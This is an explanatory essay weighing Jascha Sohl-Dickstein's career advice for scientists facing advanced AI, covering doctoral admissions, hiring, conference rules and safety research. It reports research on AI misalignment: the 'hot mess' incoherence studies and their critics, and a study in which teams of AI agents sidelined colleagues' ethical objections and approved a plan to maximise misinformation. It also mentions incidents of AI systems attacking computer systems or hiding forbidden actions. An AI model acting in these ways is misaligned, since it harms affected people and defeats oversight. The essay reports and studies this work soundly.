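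Isola also says the skills transfer to many kinds of future work. But he is writing for students of AI, who he thinks are in about as good a position to adapt as anyone, and a doctoral student in medieval history can't assume the same. When students ask how they will get credit if AI models absorb their methods, he suggests taking pride in the contribution, but admits this is "easier said than done".

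In *Letter to a PhD student*, the mathematician David Bessis answers someone finishing a doctorate who had heard that AGI would arrive in one to three years. Bessis thinks that unlikely, but he expects AI to wipe out many traditional academic career strategies. He tells the student to finish the PhD anyway. He argues that technical skills will keep their value even if AI takes over the tasks, because learning them changes how a person thinks and prepares her to work with later technology. Art students still copy the old masters for the same reason.

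Bessis treats taking a postdoc or tenure-track job as a separate decision, which depends on a person's finances, opportunities and priorities. He thinks it is fine to stay early in a career because the work is fun and teaches you a lot, but that researchers should later ask what value they bring to the world. Asking this led him to give up a permanent research post at 35. He also warns that doctoral students tend to underestimate themselves, which makes AI look more threatening to them than it should.

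Bessis and Sohl-Dickstein reach different conclusions, but neither thinks a PhD should lead automatically to a postdoc, and both tell people to do what they most want to do. Unlike Sohl-Dickstein, Bessis believes that deciding what is worth studying will remain a human task for the foreseeable future. He points out that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and that the United States now has a shortage of them. The example shows that automating one task needn't eliminate a job. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because AGI would automate more than one task.

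Jonathan Chu's *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Times Higher Education, 2026) addresses the AGI case more directly. It replies to Sohl-Dickstein without naming him. Its first sentence mentions a warning from an Anthropic researcher and links to the X thread in which Sohl-Dickstein posted his advice. Chu argues that keeping humans "in the loop" is useless if they are too far behind the research frontier to spot AI's mistakes. Chu therefore expects policymakers and companies to value experts with deep knowledge and a reputation for sound judgement.

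Wouter Mol's *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (2026) extends this to universities. He argues that even if computers produce all the answers, people will want to understand them and decide which questions matter. He therefore thinks universities should concentrate on training people to understand, and leave AI companies to compete over discoveries. Mol also warns that students who ask AI for immediate answers will lose the ability to reason through hard problems. When he needs to understand something, he has Claude question him instead of giving him the answer.

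Chu and Mol make a good case that society needs experts, but a student also needs someone to pay for her expertise. Companies may decide that it is cheaper to have a second AI check the first than to hire a person. Society might also need only a few trusted experts, which would help established professors more than new graduates. Their argument is strongest while AI still makes mistakes that a well-trained person can catch. After that, a human expert would be useful mainly because people trust her and can hold her responsible.

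### Admissions, jobs and the value of a paper

The number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in the United States fell by 9.9% between 2024 and 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). A Chinese news report, 周 (2026), *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, points to uncertain federal funding and immigration policy, so AI doesn't appear to be the main cause. It reports that enrollment fell by 16.2% among students on temporary visas and 4.4% among citizens and permanent residents, which means visa holders account for about three-quarters of the drop.

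The decline continued in 2026, when 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for the autumn than a year earlier, according to a survey cited by 周. There are exceptions, such as the University of Arizona, which expected a 1% rise (Sannappanavar, 2026, *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid nationwide decline*). LaChance (2026), in *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes figures showing that international applications fell by 21% while domestic ones rose by 3%. Forecasts of AGI have evidently not put Americans off applying. With fewer places available, a student who leaves a programme now may struggle to get back in if AGI comes late, which is another reason to finish.

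Jobs after the PhD are becoming more unequal. In Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the strongest theory students to find good positions and the next tier to have a harder time finding one. Wealthy universities are hiring, while many others have made cuts or stopped hiring. This fits the first half of Sohl-Dickstein's prediction about top people, but Fortnow attributes it mostly to university finances, and his evidence is anecdotal.

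AI is also creating academic jobs. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026) report in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* that, despite a hiring freeze, Harvard's science departments opened at least five searches for faculty who will apply AI to their work. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes soaring demand for philosophers of AI in an otherwise bleak humanities job market. Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) announces more than 120 early-career posts in AI-enabled science. For now, a young scientist who wants to stay in academia improves her chances by combining AI with another subject.

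Papers are becoming weaker evidence of a scientist's ability. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI lets authors solve important open problems without understanding them. For 2027, the committee limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public under the authors' names and required a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by November 16 counts as withdrawn. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665, though withdrawals over missing videos may lower the final number.

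Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000, according to the STOC committee. ICLR now lets each author submit up to 20 papers. The limit is hardest on beginners, because authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field can submit only one.

Universities face the same problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, worries that candidates will word their disclosures of AI use carefully and that AI now seems to write many recommendation letters. He endorses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by asking them to explain the ideas at a blackboard.

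Something similar already exists in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few publications. But she encountered the practice in only one or two of the jobs she applied for.

In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Clément Canonne (2026) argues that senior academics owe their junior colleagues a plan of this kind, instead of despair from the comfort of a permanent job. The three-work limit favours people with long records, because papers from before July 2026 don't count towards it. But a student starting now would gain little from a fourth paper, so she could spend longer on each one or try an odd project that might fail. That makes Sohl-Dickstein's advice to choose weirder projects safer to follow. She would still have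 to explain the results herself, so some of the time AI saves her on a proof would go into learning it.

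## Working on AI safety and AI's effects on society

Sohl-Dickstein told his MIT audience that people can influence AI, and that the common view that they can't is "utterly false". He argued that AI is still early in its exponential growth, so small choices now can have huge consequences. If computing power for AI grows 10,000-fold by about 2030, as he thinks possible, the growth so far will look almost flat on a graph with a linear scale.

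### How much influence can one person have?

One of his examples is email. Around 1980 two scientists proposed a standard way of exchanging it, so people can now email each other even if their accounts are with different companies. Nobody did the same for chat until about a decade later, and he thinks that is why most chat apps still can't exchange messages. Another is HeLa, the first line of human cells that kept dividing indefinitely in the laboratory. George Gey, who grew the cells, gave them away freely, and they transformed human biology. But doctors had taken them from a cancer patient, Henrietta Lacks, without her permission, which Sohl-Dickstein says left the field on "a shaky foundation".

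Growth alone doesn't give early choices this kind of influence. Suppose ten people start a new line of research in a field of 1,000, where they make up 1%. If every part of the field then grows tenfold, 100 people will work on their line in a field of 10,000, which is still 1%. Ten people who start a line then will make up only 0.1%. Starting early therefore gives a group ten times the share, but that share won't rise above 1% unless newcomers prefer the group's work to everyone else's.

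Lock-in can make a change last. Each new user of email made the standard more useful to the next, until switching became very hard. Institutions can have a similar effect, and Sohl-Dickstein lists the founding of the American Medical Association on his slides. A scientist who wants lasting influence on AI should therefore look for something that others will have to adopt, such as a safety test that regulators require. Even a good standard may fail. Companies that profit from keeping users inside their own apps, for example, have little reason to adopt open standards for chat.

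Sohl-Dickstein also chose examples he already knew had mattered and left out proposals from the same years that had little effect, so his list can't show what a typical early choice achieves. Some of the results would probably have happened without the early choices he credits. His slides include PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them, but the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed a similar method at about the same time.

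Two other examples on the slides, introducing rabbits to Australia for food and choosing lead as a petrol additive, did great harm. The settlers who brought the rabbits did not expect them to overrun the continent. Sohl-Dickstein calls leverage a responsibility as well as a power. Lock-in also preserves mistakes, so a scientist who is unsure whether a choice will do good has a reason to keep it easy to reverse.

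### The six areas he recommends

Sohl-Dickstein puts AI for science first on his list because he thinks scientific understanding is almost purely good on average. He suggests using AI to model fusion reactors, the weather, new materials and large groups of neurons. Some fields are riskier than his view implies, since a model that can screen out toxic molecules can also be used to find them.

He also recommends studying AI models as scientific objects. He describes interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, as neuroscience on AI, and considers it still very primitive. Psychologists, economists and statistical physicists could also apply their methods to models. He thinks neuroscientists are well suited to studying models because they already know how to study thinking systems and can inspect everything inside a model.

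Sohl-Dickstein sees safety research as a small field with a hugely important subject. Models increasingly act on their own, and he worries that they will be able to guide someone without a high-school education through making a bioweapon. Researchers haven't yet agreed on how to classify the risks, so a newcomer can still help decide which questions researchers study.

His fourth area is predicting what future AI will be able to do and how it will behave. He thinks groups of interacting AI agents are especially neglected. A listener at MIT wanted to add reliability to the list, pointing out that aircraft designers accept about one serious failure in a billion hours and that nobody would board a plane with a 98% chance of arriving. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that predicting failures was very important.

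The fifth area is access and fairness, because Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to increase inequality massively by default. This work includes building better user interfaces, but much of it requires staying pragmatic amid culture-war arguments. He likes the idea of taxing the text that models generate to fund some form of universal income. He would exempt a model's internal reasoning, since taxing it would encourage companies to compress it until nobody could read it.

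Finally, Sohl-Dickstein recommends working in policy. Governments badly need people who understand the technology, but most of them don't want to give up research or accept the stress, politics and lower pay. The few who take these jobs can therefore have great influence. A newcomer might explain to a legislator's staff what a test for bioweapons knowledge can detect, or help design one at a government institute. He favours laws that make companies run such tests and publish the results. Many policy jobs require living in a capital such as Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance.

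### Is the safety field still small?

According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks, compared with an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical staff numbers fit a growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate, the technical field would have just under 800 people by the end of 2026.

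The author counted staff at organisations that work on safety. Commenters replied that this leaves out many academics and Chinese institutes, though it also includes some people who mostly do other things. But even if the count missed nine out of ten technical researchers, the true figure would be 6,000, which is small compared with the 60,000 submissions to the ICLR conference alone. Sohl-Dickstein's claim still holds for anyone who takes the risks seriously, although a newcomer now makes up half as large a share of the technical field as in 2022.

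Newcomers usually enter the field through mentored research fellowships that last a few months. To prepare, a student could take a published test of whether a model follows its developer's rules, run the test on a newer model and try to explain any difference in the results. The field is short of senior researchers to supervise beginners, so an experienced scientist from another subject may add more than the field's small size suggests, and a beginner may add less.

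Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. The team also has to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

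Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both changes fit Sohl-Dickstein's preference for short, targeted projects. They leave fewer people working towards a complete explanation of neural networks, so a newcomer who chooses that goal is less likely to duplicate others' work. But she should first ask why two of the teams that know the problem best now expect other work to achieve more.

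### The "hot mess" theory

In his own safety research, Sohl-Dickstein examines the fear that a very intelligent machine will single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. In the standard example, a company asks an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments to cover the Earth in paperclip factories. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that smarter agents are more coherent, meaning that they pursue one set of goals more consistently. He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine themselves.

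Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, and some of them drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the smarter the first group thought an entity was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was.

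He called this a pilot experiment, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have judged some clever plans incoherent because they couldn't follow them. An incoherent AI could still do harm. Sohl-Dickstein suggests estimating an agent's effectiveness by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

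Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested the idea on AI models directly. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. They measure incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

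The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

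Critics on the forum LessWrong think this goes too far. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. By the paper's measure it is almost completely incoherent, yet it hardly ever errs, so it could pursue a harmful goal competently. He adds that the paper largely excludes, by assumption, models that scheme to deceive people. Hägele and colleagues concede that their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

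*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether longer reasoning makes models more incoherent. Models reason for longer on harder questions, which complicates the comparison. Hägele and colleagues did compare longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were much more incoherent although about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, rather than the cause of its incoherence.

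### Organisations of AI agents

In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether human organisations are more coherent than individuals, and whether AI developers should therefore focus on getting many models to work together. A paper he later co-authored, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), gives a reason for caution. It compares single AI agents with teams built from the same model.

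The researchers gave agents 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, agents acted as a consultancy and emailed one another to write a proposal for a client. The researchers took these cases from US enforcement actions, such as one against a lender that had discriminated between borrowers. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

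An AI grader scored the consultancy proposals against principles from Claude's constitution, the document that Anthropic uses to train its models' behaviour. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows the organisations' average score minus that of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
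|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations achieved better business results but behaved less ethically than single agents on every kind of task. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap on those requests. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing their origin also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38. The layout of the organisation made little difference across 90 versions.

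The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents given these tasks rarely considered ethics. When an agent did raise a concern, its colleagues ignored the concern and then stopped emailing the agent. In one software run, an agent that had designed a balanced way of choosing news articles still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

At MIT in August 2025, before the paper was finished, Sohl-Dickstein said that such organisations were "in general, less aligned", but the published claim is narrower. The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on two of the three kinds of task, and most of the business advantage disappeared with it. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. As his advice about fast-moving AI would suggest, the numbers for one model soon went out of date, but the method remains useful. Shen and colleagues published their prompts,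 code and graders, so a newcomer can repeat the comparison with each new model.

### Should scientists help AI grow faster?

Sohl-Dickstein told the MIT audience that the best projects let scaling happen faster, "at least if you're optimizing for impact". A year later, in July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees who wanted to be able to slow down signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

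In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

The best reply on Sohl-Dickstein's behalf is that his project rubric includes a question about positive impact, which he says matters more as the possible impact grows. Someone who thinks faster AI will save lives can consistently follow his advice on scaling, but someone who agrees with the letter can't. She also can't excuse the work as redundant. If other groups are about to publish the same training method, his own rule is that she should do something else. If nobody else would find it for years, her work does speed AI up. She can still work in any of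 the six areas, including policy, where a slowdown would need people who can check whether companies are complying.

### Is safety too obvious a choice?

Sohl-Dickstein also tells scientists to avoid projects that everyone thinks are a good idea, yet he recommends working on safety, which the heads of leading AI companies now call urgent. These are compatible if the warning applies to projects and not to whole fields. People can agree that safety matters while almost nobody studies a particular question within it. He believed this was true of groups of agents in 2025. A newcomer should therefore find out how many people are working on her exact question. She is likely to find more people working on interpretability, which is already one of the largest categories of technical safety work.

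The rule works less well for routine safety work. Someone has to repeat the same tests on every new model, and everyone agrees this is a good idea. Sohl-Dickstein's exception for companies that must match their rivals should also cover a government institute that can't rely on a company's own results.

### Advice from an Anthropic employee

Sohl-Dickstein's employer, Anthropic, gains from much of this advice. It sells the tools he tells scientists to use and hires the kind of researchers he encourages. It also benefits when people believe that AI will soon be very powerful and that safety research can make it go well. Its financial stake has become more visible since the talk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by late October 2026 it had filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public.

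Some of the advice does not serve Anthropic's interests. Mandatory testing and a tax on generated text would cost the company money, and a technical expert who joins a government may end up regulating it. The study of AI organisations was also unflattering, since the gap appeared most clearly in Anthropic's models. The "hot mess" research deserves more suspicion, because its conclusion that AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently suits a company that builds AI.

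Working at such a company can also affect what a researcher says in public. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, he published his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He says he spoke only for himself but showed the post to both organisations' communications staff first. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. A young scientist could agree with him and still reasonably take a job there, but one who wants to criticise AI companies freely has a good reason to work at a university.
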